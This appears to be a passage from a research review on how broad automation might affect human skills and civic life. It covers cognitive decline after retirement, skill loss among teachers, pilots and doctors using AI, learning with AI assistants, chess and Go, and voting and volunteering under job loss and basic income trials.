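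Literature reviews reach more cautious conclusions. Coe and colleagues found 42 studies that met their criteria and judged only 12 to have a low risk of bias. Twenty studies found that cognitive ability fell after retirement, and six found no significant effect. Of the studies that examined the timing or length of retirement, 14 linked later or shorter retirement to better cognitive ability, and three found no significant difference. But studies that accounted for the influence of health on retirement, and adjusted for factors such as education, were more likely to find no significant effect.

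White, Arp and Coe conclude in a draft of their review that the evidence tends to support "use it or lose it" but is "far from convincing". The abstract of the published version (2025) does not repeat that phrase. It reports that most studies find leaving work has either no effect or a negative effect on cognitive ability, and that a few find a benefit for people in manual jobs or skilled trades. Norma Coe also worked on two of the studies that found no harm, although the review describes those studies' limitations too.

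Coe (2025) later presented an expanded version of the review with 62 studies. Of these, 28 found that delaying retirement had cognitive benefits and four did not. Many of the 62 studies only show correlations, and counting gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, so the result may not be much clearer than the earlier review's. If healthy people tend to retire later, any of the 28 studies that don't account for this could mistake the effects of good health for a benefit of delaying retirement.

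On health more broadly, *Impact of retirement transition on health, well-being and health behaviours*, a European Commission overview of 15 systematic reviews, also calls the evidence inconclusive. Retirement probably lowers memory and reasoning scores somewhat for many people in their sixties, especially after several years, but the size of the loss is uncertain and some people improve. The results from the German and English reforms and the longer-term results in Arnhold's study are not easy to explain if retirement has no effect.

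### What fills the day

If mental exercise matters, the effect of retirement should depend on what people do instead of work. Americans aged 65 to 74 watch an average of 3.82 hours of television on weekdays and 4.48 hours on weekend days, according to 2023 government figures that Coe and colleagues report. That makes

5 × 3.82 + 2 × 4.48 = about 28 hours a week,

or most of the hours in a full-time job. Retirees of this age have nearly seven hours of leisure a day, and television takes up more of it than any other activity. Americans also sleep more as they reach retirement age, and spend more time on sport and on caring for others.

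These figures show how people in their sixties and seventies spend their time, but not whether television worsens their memory. Most surveys that test memory record little about daily activities, so researchers can seldom compare retirees who watch television all day with those who learn the piano. Even when they can, people with good memories may be more likely to take up the piano. Coe cites research suggesting that reading and art might reduce the decline after retirement, but that research has the same problem.

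In the English study, work improved cognitive scores mainly among single women, and the benefit appeared in routine jobs as well as managerial ones. Women who live alone probably lose more company when they retire, so the IFS suggests that social contact explains much of the benefit. If so, even a job with easy tasks may help because it makes people talk to colleagues and customers. An automated society could replace that contact more easily than the mental demands of accountancy or surgery.

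Exercise may help in the same way. In the study by Sato and colleagues, people who were physically active before retirement were among those who gained most. But they were also healthier and richer, and the study did not test whether exercise itself caused the gains.

Still, people may not find good substitutes for work on their own. The German basic income recipients' extra time with friends might help keep their minds active, but there is no clear evidence that they or the Americans took up the demanding activities that should preserve cognitive ability if "use it or lose it" is right.

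### What word recall can show about judgement

Remembering ten words is only a small part of what overseers of AI systems would have to do, and the word-recall test was never meant to measure judgement. Researchers use it because it is quick and because this kind of memory is especially sensitive to ageing, so the test is good at detecting early decline in older people.

Very low scores are associated with practical difficulties. Sledge (2025), in *Pension system overhaul looms as over 65s face growing risk*, describes IFS research in which people whose scores fell below 7 out of 20 were about £30,000 poorer eight to ten years later than people whose scores had held up. They may have managed their money badly, but the IFS's *Cognitive decline and financial wealth at older ages* notes that they may also have had good reasons to spend more, such as for help around the house.

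Most changes that researchers link to retirement are much smaller. Someone who recalls 10 words instead of 11 is still well above that threshold, and Coe and colleagues ask whether such changes have any practical importance. The German women's lower scores, for example, did not lead to more diagnoses of cognitive disorders. Few of the rigorous studies measure whether people can still live independently, let alone whether they can check complicated work.

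A small average loss could still reduce the number of people with exceptional ability, as the earlier example of a 0.2 SD fall showed. But the people with the best word recall are not necessarily the best at finding faults in an AI system. Experienced engineers rely heavily on what they already know, and the German study found no clear loss of crystallised ability. An engineer whose recall has slowed might still recognise a fault that a younger person with a perfect recall score would miss.

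These results are even harder to apply to younger adults. Almost everyone who took the tests was over 50, an age at which memory is already declining, and leaving work may only speed up that decline. A healthy 25-year-old without a job might lose nothing measurable for decades. The women affected by Ireland's marriage bar are among the few people in this research who left work that early, but researchers tested them only in old age. Work raised test scores among refugees in Bangladesh, many of whom were younger, but the reason may be that it improved their mood.

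Education may matter more for young people's cognitive ability than having a job. Differences in schooling could account for much of the memory loss that Rohwedder and Willis first attributed to retirement. If people studied less because they never expected to need a job, their abilities could be lower than those of today's retirees, even if stopping work did them no harm.

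## How skills fade when they are not used

To measure practised skills like landing a plane or teaching a class, researchers have to watch people do the task or look at the results. Skill depreciation is the gradual loss of a learned skill that someone no longer uses. Deskilling happens when a machine takes over a task, including when people never learn the skill because the machine could already do it. Broad automation could cause both, since people would leave their jobs and have machines to help with most of what they still did.

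### How a fixed yearly loss adds up

Economists often treat skill as a stock that loses a fixed fraction each year and gains something from practice:

skill next year = skill this year × (1 − rate of loss) + gain from practice

Suppose that a worker's skill is 100 and that she loses 4.3% of it a year, a rate that comes from a study of Greek teachers. To stay level, she has to gain 4.3 points a year from practice. If she stops practising, then after ten years she has

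100 × 0.957¹⁰ = 64.

If she keeps up half her usual practice, that practice adds 2.15 points a year. Her skill still falls, but it levels off at 50, where the yearly loss is also 2.15 points.

| Time | No practice | Half the usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 96 | 98 |
| 5 years | 80 | 90 |
| 10 years | 64 | 82 |
| 20 years | 42 | 71 |
| In the long run | 0 | 50 |

At this rate, a person loses half of a skill after about 16 years without practice. A society whose experts had all stopped working could therefore look fairly competent for a decade or more, and few people might notice the loss until many of those experts had died.

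The model makes the strong assumption that people forget at a constant rate, although they often forget quickly at first and then more slowly. It also assumes that an hour of practice adds the same amount at every level of skill. In *The enrichment paradox*, by contrast, practice adds less as people approach their peak, so a small amount is enough to keep most of their ability. That is partly why people in its model keep so much capability when 20% of tasks are reserved for them. In the simpler model, a fifth of the usual practice would eventually preserve only a fifth of the skill.

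### Greek teachers waiting for a post

The 4.3% rate comes from *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience* (Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, 2022). Until 2011, Greece promised everyone with an education degree a job in a state school, but there were too few jobs, so graduates joined a waiting list ordered by the date they received their degree. That date depended on things like how quickly a professor entered a grade, so two graduates who finished in the same month could wait quite different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their ability.

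The researchers measured teachers' skill by their students' exam results. In 22 high schools, each extra year a teacher had spent waiting instead of teaching lowered students' scores by about 0.05 standard deviations and their chance of getting into university by 1.8 percentage points. The researchers also looked at teachers of subjects outside the national exams, such as music, who came from the same kind of waiting list. How long those teachers had waited made no difference to exam results, which suggests that the main finding does not simply reflect differences between schools.

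A teacher who waits a year may forget things, but also misses a year of experience. To separate the two, Dinerstein and colleagues used national data to compare teachers who had the same experience but had waited for different lengths of time. They estimated that teachers lose 4.3% of their skill each year and that a year of teaching adds 6.8%. Someone who teaches therefore improves by

6.8 − 4.3 = 2.5% a year,

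while someone who waits gets worse by 4.3%. If both rates held for ten years, the teacher who waited would end up about half as skilled as an equally able colleague who had worked throughout.

The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about 0.6% to 8% a year. After ten years without practice, a teacher might have anywhere from 94% to 43% of her original skill. For more experienced teachers, the estimated loss is 17.2% a year, but that figure is so uncertain that the true loss could be zero.

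The loss also may not continue at 4.3% for ten years. If it did, the model implies that a decade of waiting would lower students' scores by 0.44 standard deviations. In the Greek schools, a difference of one standard deviation in teacher quality changes scores by 0.23 standard deviations, so ten years away would move an average teacher into roughly the worst 3%. Most of the teachers in the national data were near the start of their careers, and the researchers had few very long waits to study.

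Some of the loss may not be forgetting, since the estimate would also include any effect of ageing or of losing heart after years on a waiting list. On the other hand, some graduates probably worked informally while they waited, and any who gave private lessons would have kept in practice. In that case, a teacher who did nothing related to the job would lose more than the estimate suggests. The curriculum stayed the same throughout, so the estimate doesn't cover knowledge going out of date. A programmer who spent ten years away would lose skill both by forgetting and because the field had changed.

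### Why tests of general skills disagree

Teaching is a specialised skill. People may keep general abilities such as reading and arithmetic for longer because they also use them outside work, but the evidence on these abilities is mixed.

In *Time Out of Work and Skill Depreciation*, Edin and Gustavsson (2008) used a survey that tested Swedes in 1994 and again in 1998 on how well they could use printed information, such as a medicine label or instructions for adjusting a bicycle. People who had spent time out of work did worse on the second test than similar people who had kept working. In the 2005 working paper, Edin and Gustavsson calculate that a year out of work would move someone from the 50th percentile of the population to between the 44th and 45th. Longer absences led to proportionally larger losses.

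However, only 73 of the 622 people in that analysis were out of work in 1998, and some of them were ill. The analysis also had only two test scores for each person. If some people's abilities were already declining before 1994, and they later lost their jobs because of it, the results would look much the same. A third test could have helped to show whether this had happened.

Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2023) used more tests and a larger sample in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*. They followed Germans who had registered as unemployed in 2007 or 2008 and tested them by telephone soon afterwards, then up to three more times over three years. Participants did sums, recalled a list of words and named as many animals as they could in a minute. Those who stayed unemployed became lonelier and more depressed, and the longer they were out of work, the less they earned when they found a job.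 But their test scores did not fall, and some rose slightly.

Familiarity with the tests could hide a decline, but the result held in a comparison of people who stayed unemployed with people who had quickly found work and taken the same tests. Unemployed Americans over 50 showed no decline either. Americans' scores did fall after retirement, so the tests could detect at least some kinds of change.

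The German study is the stronger evidence on general abilities because it tested more unemployed people and began testing them soon after they lost their jobs. But about 300 were still unemployed after a year and only about 150 after three, so a slow decline over a decade remains possible. The study also didn't test job skills. Its results on tasks such as naming animals for a minute don't show whether an unemployed welder can still make a sound weld.

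Cohen and colleagues suggest that age could explain why the Greek study found a loss of skill and theirs did not. They cite Arellano-Bover (2022), who found that people who faced unemployment early in their careers had lower cognitive skills decades later. Young adults are usually still improving, so time out of work may stop them from gaining skills. The Greek graduates also missed the years when teachers normally improve fastest.

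### Reading and arithmetic at home

People can also use their skills without having a job. In *Age and cognitive skills*, Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues (2025) analysed literacy and numeracy tests that 3,263 German adults took twice, about three and a half years apart. On average, literacy rose until age 46 and numeracy until 41. After those ages, numeracy fell considerably and literacy only a little.

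Those averages combine people who used their skills often with people who used them less. Participants had reported how often they did things like working out a budget or reading letters and emails. Among employed people who used these skills more than average, scores showed no overall decline up to age 65, the oldest age in the study. Among those who used them less, scores started to fall in their mid-thirties. The difference also appeared within occupations. Office workers and professionals who seldom used their skills did not improve after 40, while manual workers who often used theirs mostly avoided a significant loss. Frequent use gave women less protection against a decline in numeracy.

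These results depend on a correction for luck. Someone who does unusually well on one test will probably do less well on the next, even if their skills haven't changed. Because people who use their skills a lot tend to score highly, this can make their skills seem to decline. Without the correction, frequent users appear to lose numeracy after 40. The correction is sensible, but readers who doubt it have less reason to believe the main result.

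The study also doesn't prove that use preserves skill, because people who enjoy numbers may both calculate more often and keep their ability longer. Hanushek and colleagues measured how often people used their skills before measuring how their scores changed, which makes it less likely that people used their skills less because those skills were declining. The pattern also remained when they accounted for exercise, health and drinking.

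If use does protect these skills, people without jobs could preserve them by using them at home. The researchers found similar patterns when they looked only at home use and included people without jobs. But use at work was about twice as strongly linked to improvement as use at home. People can also now ask a chatbot to do the home activities in the survey, such as budgeting and reading correspondence, which in 2012 they had to do themselves or find somebody else to do.

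### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots keep their jobs while automatic systems do much of the flying. To find out how this affects their skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different systems. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average. All had learned to fly without automation, but only two said they ever practised with all the main flying aids off.

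The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand. They did not make significantly more errors when they flew manually on the way to the airport or during the approach. They had more trouble in the busiest phase, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. In one of the two kinds of manual flying tested, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

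The pilots had more serious problems with the reasoning that computers usually do for them. They struggled to keep track of their position without a map display, decide what to do next and recognise faulty instruments. None had recently practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer. All but one could still tune in a beacon correctly, but the pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by an average of almost 4,700 feet. When they only had to control the plane by hand, their altitude errors averaged under 1,000 feet.

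Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar difference in 1971, when they trained pilots to fly on instruments and then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots' control of the plane had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to spot problems had not. American rules reflect this. Pilots can still fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but they can't fly on instruments after six months.

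Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with the fewest aids. Their performance on the reasoning tasks was linked to how often their minds wandered while automation was on. The researchers conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing. If so, watching a machine could serve as practice, but only for people who keep working out the answer themselves.

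The study tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how much ability any of them had lost. *The enrichment paradox* tries to calculate a rate of loss from other research by Casner, in which 38% of pilots failed basic tests of whether they knew what was happening around them. It treats this as a 38% loss of ability over a career. But the pilots who passed may be as good as they ever were, and some of those who failed may have only just failed.

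### Doctors who had worked with AI

Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, report some of the most direct evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills. A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera, and one of its aims is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious areas on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The relative fall was

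(28.4 − 22.4) ÷ 28.4 = 21%.

The 19 doctors were all experienced, so they had learned to find adenomas long before the AI arrived. They may have come to rely on the AI's marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with and without AI. Doctors with more patients may have been more tired or hurried. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways the researchers could not see. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. Something else probably contributed to the fall, unless the AI made doctors worse while they were using it.

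It also seems unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise adenomas. *The enrichment paradox* uses the 21% fall to estimate that doctors who rely on AI lose 2% of their ability a week. At that rate, a doctor who left everything to the AI would lose about 65% in a year. Someone who has done thousands of examinations would hardly lose the skill that fast. If the AI did cause the fall, it more likely made the doctors less attentive, and a few weeks of careful unaided work might largely reverse that. The study did not test whether their performance recovered.

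A change in habits needs a different remedy from the loss of a skill. A clinic could respond to careless searching with reminders or regular AI-free days. If doctors no longer knew what an adenoma looked like, the clinic would have to retrain them.

### People who never learn

Beginners have no old skill to return to. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks using a software library that was new to them. The programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. Those who had used AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI users had finished the tasks only about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

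The largest gap was on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a programmer most needs to check AI-written code. But some people who used AI still learned well, and they tended to ask it to explain ideas or to ask follow-up questions about the code it gave them. Many of the low scorers had let it write the code. The participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been more curious. The quiz also came right after a short session, and a programmer who worked with the library for a month might well catch up.

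*The enrichment paradox* reports that Bastani and colleagues found something similar among school students. Students who practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an AI model from 2023, later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised on their own. The disadvantage disappeared when the AI gave hints instead of answers. This suggests that students can still learn with AI if they have to solve the problem themselves.

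*The enrichment paradox* uses the 17% difference to estimate how fast people forget, but these students had learned less to begin with, not forgotten what they knew. This matters for the long-term forecast because adults who forget a skill can relearn it, while a generation that never learned it would need teachers who still had it.

People who already have a related skill can also fail to learn a new one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes experienced developers who rely heavily on AI when they write in an unfamiliar programming language. They know how good software should work, but if the AI always handles the new language, they may never learn enough of it to notice subtle mistakes.

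Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Participants described abilities that seemed to have weakened, and some felt inadequate as a result. About a quarter (74 people) said they felt dependent on chatbots, and they also agreed more strongly than the others did that they used chatbots to improve their abilities.

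The survey did not test anyone's abilities, and people can lose confidence without losing skill. Someone who compares their draft with a chatbot's may decide that they write badly, even though they write as well as they did a year ago. Still, low confidence could lead to a real loss of skill if it makes people stop trying.

### Relearning a lost skill

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, waiting until he could no longer recite them, and then timing how long he took to relearn them. If the same is true of work skills, a poor test result after years away from work would exaggerate the loss, because a short refresher course could restore much of the skill.

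The simple model leaves this out. At the rates in the Greek study, a teacher who had been away for ten years and then improved by 2.5% a year would need about 18 years to regain her original level. That seems far too pessimistic for someone who had once taught well.

The Greek data do not show a quick recovery, however. Students of teachers who had waited longer were behind by 0.036 standard deviations for each extra year of waiting in the first semester, 0.044 in the second, and 0.054 in the final exam. If the teachers had only needed a few weeks to refresh their memories, the gap should have shrunk. But they also had less classroom experience than the colleagues they were compared with, and a few weeks of revision would not replace that. Many were relatively new to teaching and may have been learning parts of the job for the first time.

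| What happened | Example | What would restore the skill |
|---|---|---|
| People still have the skill but stop applying it | Possibly the Polish doctors | A change of habit |
| People lose some of the skill | Pilots navigating without a computer | Practice, perhaps quite brief |
| People never learn it | Programmers who let AI write the code | Full training, from someone who knows how |

Broad automation would probably move a society down this table. In the first years, most former workers would only be out of practice. Twenty years later, many would need serious retraining, and most people under 40 would never have had the skills. Relearning would still be possible as long as enough experienced people were alive to teach and others had a reason to learn from them.

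### Why people still play chess and Go

Chess and Go are the best evidence that people can stay highly skilled after machines surpass them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, in 2016. For years, nobody has needed a human to find the best move in either game, yet people still spend their childhoods training to become professionals. The website Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022, though many surely play very little.

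Professional Go players made better decisions after machines had surpassed them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. Once machines were stronger, players also tried more moves that nobody had made in earlier games, and these new moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

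Some of this improvement may come from memorization. A player who learns a program's favourite openings by heart will get a higher score from a similar program without understanding the game any better. The study covered only professionals, who had strong reasons to keep up with their rivals, so it can't show whether ordinary players improved. Even so, its findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that people inevitably lose a skill once a machine has mastered it.

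The rules of the games help to explain why. Players may study with a computer but not use one during a serious game, so someone who lets the computer do all the thinking at home will lose in competition. Most work has no such rule, because it is judged by its results. A patient, for example, wants an adenoma found and does not mind how. The Polish doctors and the pilots therefore had little reason to practise unaided unless an employer or regulator required it.

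A player also finds out quickly how good a decision was, because a computer can point out a mistake and show a better move seconds after the game. The computers that made human play unnecessary are therefore also excellent for training. They help because the player has already chosen a move, much as the school students learned more when they received hints. In many jobs, feedback takes much longer, and a doctor who misses a small growth may never hear about it.

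Even here, players practice for status and money as well as for love of the game. Other people admire strong players, fans pay to watch them because they are human, and the very best can earn a living from the game. Broad automation might leave some work of this kind, in sport or music for example, but probably not enough for most people.

Finally, people choose to play Go, and those who lose interest can quit without anyone studying them as cases of declining skill. Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said AI had become an opponent nobody could defeat. Most of his colleagues kept playing, but his decision shows that being surpassed can take away even an exceptional player's motivation.

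Chess and Go show that hundreds of thousands of people will learn something difficult without the practical need that Russell emphasises, at least when the task is enjoyable and others care about the result. It is less clear how many would learn the skills that keep a society running if they did not need to. Few children hope to excel at checking the chlorine controls in a water plant, and few people would want to watch. Maintaining such skills would probably require some of what the games already have, such as simulator contests, public recognition and regular tests without a machine. Airlines already make pilots pass regular simulator checks, but they do so because passengers still depend on the pilots' skills.

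## Voting, volunteering and political engagement without work

Citizens have to judge whose interests a society's experts serve, however skilled the experts are. People who leave work gain many hours a week for voting, volunteering and following public affairs, but they also lose colleagues and often money, so they could take part more or less than before.

### Why participation could rise or fall

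The resource model, a leading theory of political participation, holds that people take part when they have enough time, money and skill. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) explains that, on this view, affluent people vote more because they can afford to do more of everything. The model gives no clear forecast for broad automation. Free time would increase, income would depend on how society shared the proceeds, and civic skills might decline, since many adults learn at work how to run a meeting or argue a case in front of strangers.

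People without jobs might also feel they have less stake in politics. Geys and Sørensen, in *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* (2025), suggest that people who pay a lot of tax may care more about how the government spends it. But people who depended on the state for their whole income would have a strong reason to care who ran it.

Hirvonen and colleagues contrast the resource model with an interpretive one, in which people learn how much they matter from their dealings with public offices. They cite American research which found that people on a closely supervised welfare programme came to believe that government did not listen to people like them, and voted less. Other writers argue instead that requiring claimants to look for work draws them into society.

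The effect of job loss on volunteering is equally hard to predict. Kunze and Suppa (2017), in *Bowling alone or bowling at all?*, point out that volunteering could replace a job by providing some of the same non-financial benefits. But people who have lost a job may feel ashamed to appear in public, or be too preoccupied with finding another one.

### After job loss

Kunze and Suppa tested these predictions with a German survey that followed about 34,600 people of working age between 1991 and 2011. Participants reported how often they volunteered in clubs or social services, went out, met friends and helped other people, on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (at least once a week). The researchers compared each person's answers in and out of work, and looked separately at people who had lost their jobs because their workplace closed.

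Unemployed people went less often to the cinema, concerts and other public events. They met and helped friends and relatives more. Their volunteering did not clearly change.

A result like that could mean that job loss has no effect, or that the study was too small to find one. As a rule of thumb, a study will detect an effect four times out of five if the effect is at least 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance. For volunteering among all unemployed people, the standard error was about 0.010 points, so the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was

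2.8 × 0.010 = 0.028 points.

That equals about 3 people in 100 moving one step on the scale, for example from volunteering monthly to volunteering less often. Far fewer people had lost their jobs through workplace closures, so the smallest detectable effect for them was about 0.11 points, or 11 people in 100 moving one step. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that unemployed people abandon or take up voluntary work in large numbers, but it could have missed a moderate change after a closure.

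The same data also suggest that most people don't need more spare time to volunteer. When people had three or more children, they did less of everything else in the survey but volunteered more, by 0.10 points. They must have had less free time than almost anyone else. Presumably their children's schools and sports clubs needed help and asked for it.

Money explains surprisingly little of the retreat from public life. Surveys described earlier suggested that unemployed people go on fewer outings because they can't afford them. But when Kunze and Suppa adjusted for household income, the fall in trips to the cinema and similar events shrank only from 0.068 to 0.062 points:

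(0.068 − 0.062) ÷ 0.068 = 9%.

The figure for cultural events was 12%. But current income doesn't measure fear about the future. A family whose income has held up so far may still stop buying tickets in case the money runs out.

Shame may explain more of the gap in outings between unemployed and employed people, since the gap shrank or disappeared in counties where unemployment was well above average. That would be encouraging for a society in which most people had no job, but tickets may also be cheaper in those counties, which could explain the smaller gap.

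People who had lost their jobs worried much more about their own finances, but no more or less about peace, crime or the environment. They seemed to still care about public matters, although people can worry about crime without following what the government does about it. These averages may also hide large differences between people. In a later paper, *Who Is Bowling Alone?* (2020), Kunze and Suppa found that unemployment greatly reduced the public social life of some people but had different effects on others.

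Evidence on voting is harder to interpret. In the Finnish areas that Hirvonen and colleagues studied, 36% of unemployed people voted in the 2017 municipal elections, compared with 63% of employed people. Much of that gap probably existed before anyone lost a job, because people with less education are less likely to vote and more likely to be unemployed.

Job loss can also change how people vote. *Labour market disadvantage, political orientations and voting* (Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff, 2015), a study of the Netherlands, describes three possible reactions to a bad experience in the labour market. Some people come to favour redistribution and vote for parties that promise it. Others lose confidence in their ability to influence politics and don't vote. A third group stops believing that politicians listen and turns to protest parties. Only the second group withdraws from politics, so a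 study of turnout alone would miss the other two reactions.

The same researchers later questioned whether unemployment reduces political involvement by taking away the skills and contacts people get at work. In *Off to a Bad Start* (2017), Emmenegger and colleagues studied political interest in early adulthood, when most people have had little time to gain either from a job. This age group is especially relevant to broad automation because many young adults would never have a first job. If political interest depends on experiences at that age, a generation could grow up less engaged even if its parents stayed active.

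### After retirement

Age also affects voting and volunteering. Turnout tends to rise over most of adult life, so pensioners may vote more than workers for reasons unrelated to leaving a job. Volunteering in the German survey instead peaked in people's early forties and had fallen by their late fifties to roughly the level of their early twenties, after adjusting for things like marriage and children.

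Kunze and Suppa's estimates adjust for age and compare the same people over time. When people under 65 left the labour force, their volunteering did not clearly change, and the study could have detected a change of about 0.03 points. They went out less, did less sport, and spent more time with friends and relatives. Unemployed people showed much the same pattern, even though people outside the labour force were not looking for work and many had presumably chosen to stop working.

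But this group mixes early retirees with full-time parents, students and people too ill to work. If early retirees volunteered more and ill people volunteered less, the two changes could cancel out. The survey sample also stopped at 64, before many people retire.

Geys and Sørensen found that lottery wins in Norway raised turnout mainly among people aged 66 and over, by 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points. They suggest that extra income makes it easier for some older people to keep up the habit of voting. This is a reason to expect generous pensions to support turnout, but the study doesn't show how retirement itself affects voting, because it compares winners with other people of the same age.

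Chan and colleagues recommend civic roles and volunteering to replace what people lose when they leave work. The German survey and the German basic income trial both suggest that free time alone would not lead most people to take up such roles. Someone would probably have to create these roles and invite people to fill them.

### Extra money without losing a job

The American basic income trial directly tested the resource model, since recipients had more money and slightly more free time. Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect on political participation or engagement, and could rule out one as large as the usual turnout gap between higher- and lower-income Americans. Recipients' political preferences, trust in government and support for democracy barely changed.

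The turnout result is fairly reliable because it comes from official voting records, according to OpenResearch. Nearly all recipients also told interviewers that the money had not changed how much they took part. But the trial's advance plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, excluded people on disability benefits or housing subsidies, who might have lost that support. The trial therefore provides little evidence about some of the people furthest from work.

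A small effect could still have escaped notice. If about half of the participants voted, the standard error of a simple comparison between 1,000 recipients and 2,000 other people would be

√(0.25 ÷ 1,000 + 0.25 ÷ 2,000) = 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

The smallest effect such a comparison could reliably detect is 2.8 times as large, or a little over 5 points. Adjusting for how often people had voted before would lower that minimum, but probably not enough to detect a rise of 2 points.

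Studies of lottery winners can detect smaller effects because there are many more winners. Doherty, Gerber and Green used lottery winners in 2006 to study attitudes to redistribution. Geys and Sørensen later used them to study voting, linking Norway's register of lottery prizes to official turnout records for four elections between 2015 and 2021. They compared people who had won more than 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) with others who had won a prize at some point, so nearly everyone in the comparison played the lottery.

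A win in the two years before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 points, while earlier wins had no clear effect. The median prize was 250,000 kroner, enough to move someone three or four tenths of the way up the income distribution that year. Norwegians that much further up vote more by 9.2 to 13.4 points, so the windfall produced at most about a fifth of the usual gap:

1.9 ÷ 9.2 = 21%.

Geys and Sørensen conclude that most of the link between income and voting comes from things that affect both, such as education and family background. The comparison may slightly understate the effect of income, because a prize raises income for one year, while people with high incomes have often had them for decades. But they also looked at people whose earnings had risen by a similar amount and found that turnout increased by only 0.6 to 4.1 points.

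Finland's basic income trial seems to have raised turnout even though most recipients were no richer. Hirvonen and colleagues could match 655 of the 2,000 recipients to electronic voting records. In the municipal elections of April 2017, four months after the payments began, recipients' turnout was 2.9 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 36%. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 6 points.

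The rise came entirely from the middle half of participants, whose age, education and other characteristics made them neither very likely nor very unlikely to vote. Their turnout rose by 6.5 points, or by 8.4 with a different method of grouping people. It was still 4.9 points higher in the 2019 national elections, after the payments had ended, but by 2021 the difference was no longer clear.

Hirvonen and colleagues note that 6.5 points is about a quarter of the gap in turnout between unemployed and employed Finns. For the average recipient, though, the trial closed much less of it:

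2.9 ÷ (63 − 36) = 11%.

| Change | Outcome | Estimated effect | Smallest effect the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss in Germany, any cause | Volunteering, scale of 1 to 4 | No clear change (−0.01) | 0.03 |
| Job loss in Germany, workplace closure | Volunteering, scale of 1 to 4 | No clear change (−0.02) | 0.11 |
| American basic income | Turnout | No clear change | Roughly 5 points or slightly less |
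| Finnish basic income, all recipients | Turnout | +2.9 points, possibly chance | 4.5 points |
| Finnish basic income, middle half | Turnout | +6.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Norwegian lottery win | Turnout | +1.6 to 1.9 points | About 2 points |

The Finnish and American results may be compatible, because an effect of 2 or 3 points in both countries would fit both trials. The Finnish estimate for the middle half may also be too high, because a study of that size would usually produce a clear result only if chance had exaggerated the effect.

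If the Finnish effect is real, extra money is unlikely to be the reason. Turnout rose by 5.4 points among people who stayed unemployed for most of 2017. For them, the main change was that they no longer had to prove they were looking for a job. Turnout did not rise among those who found work and so gained money, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Results from a survey near the end of the trial fit this explanation. Compared with the comparison group, recipients scored 0.17 SD higher on trust in parliament, 0.16 SD higher on trust in politicians, and 0.23 SD higher on feeling able to influence social issues. The survey was large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.14 SD. Its low response rate is a greater problem, because recipients who were pleased with the trial may have been more likely to answer the phone. Hirvonen and colleagues reweighted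 the answers to match the ages and education of the wider group, but this can't correct for differences in gratitude between recipients who responded and those who didn't.

Who pays may also matter. Finnish recipients got their money from the state, while American recipients knew that theirs came from a non-profit organisation. OpenResearch suggests that money changes people's politics mainly when they credit or blame the government for it. Hirvonen and colleagues also cite studies in Alaska and Brazil in which public payments appeared to raise turnout. Under broad automation, an income from the state with few conditions might therefore do more to keep people voting than the same income from a company or charity.

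### Taking part and knowing enough to judge

People can vote in every election without knowing enough to hold politicians to account. Finnish voters have to choose one candidate, often from hundreds, and the parties list their candidates alphabetically. The voting records show that some basic income recipients voted, but not whether they could tell the candidates apart.

Even in a society where most adults work, many voters know little about the people they elect. Broockman (2025) describes a survey of thousands of voters in 27 American districts during the 2024 congressional elections. By election day, they could correctly identify 40% of the candidates' positions on issues. In the primaries, where parties choose their candidates, voters managed only 22%. This knowledge seems to affect votes, since people who learned that a candidate agreed with them on an issue were about 14 points more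 likely to vote for that candidate. (Some may have liked the candidate first and assumed that they agreed.)

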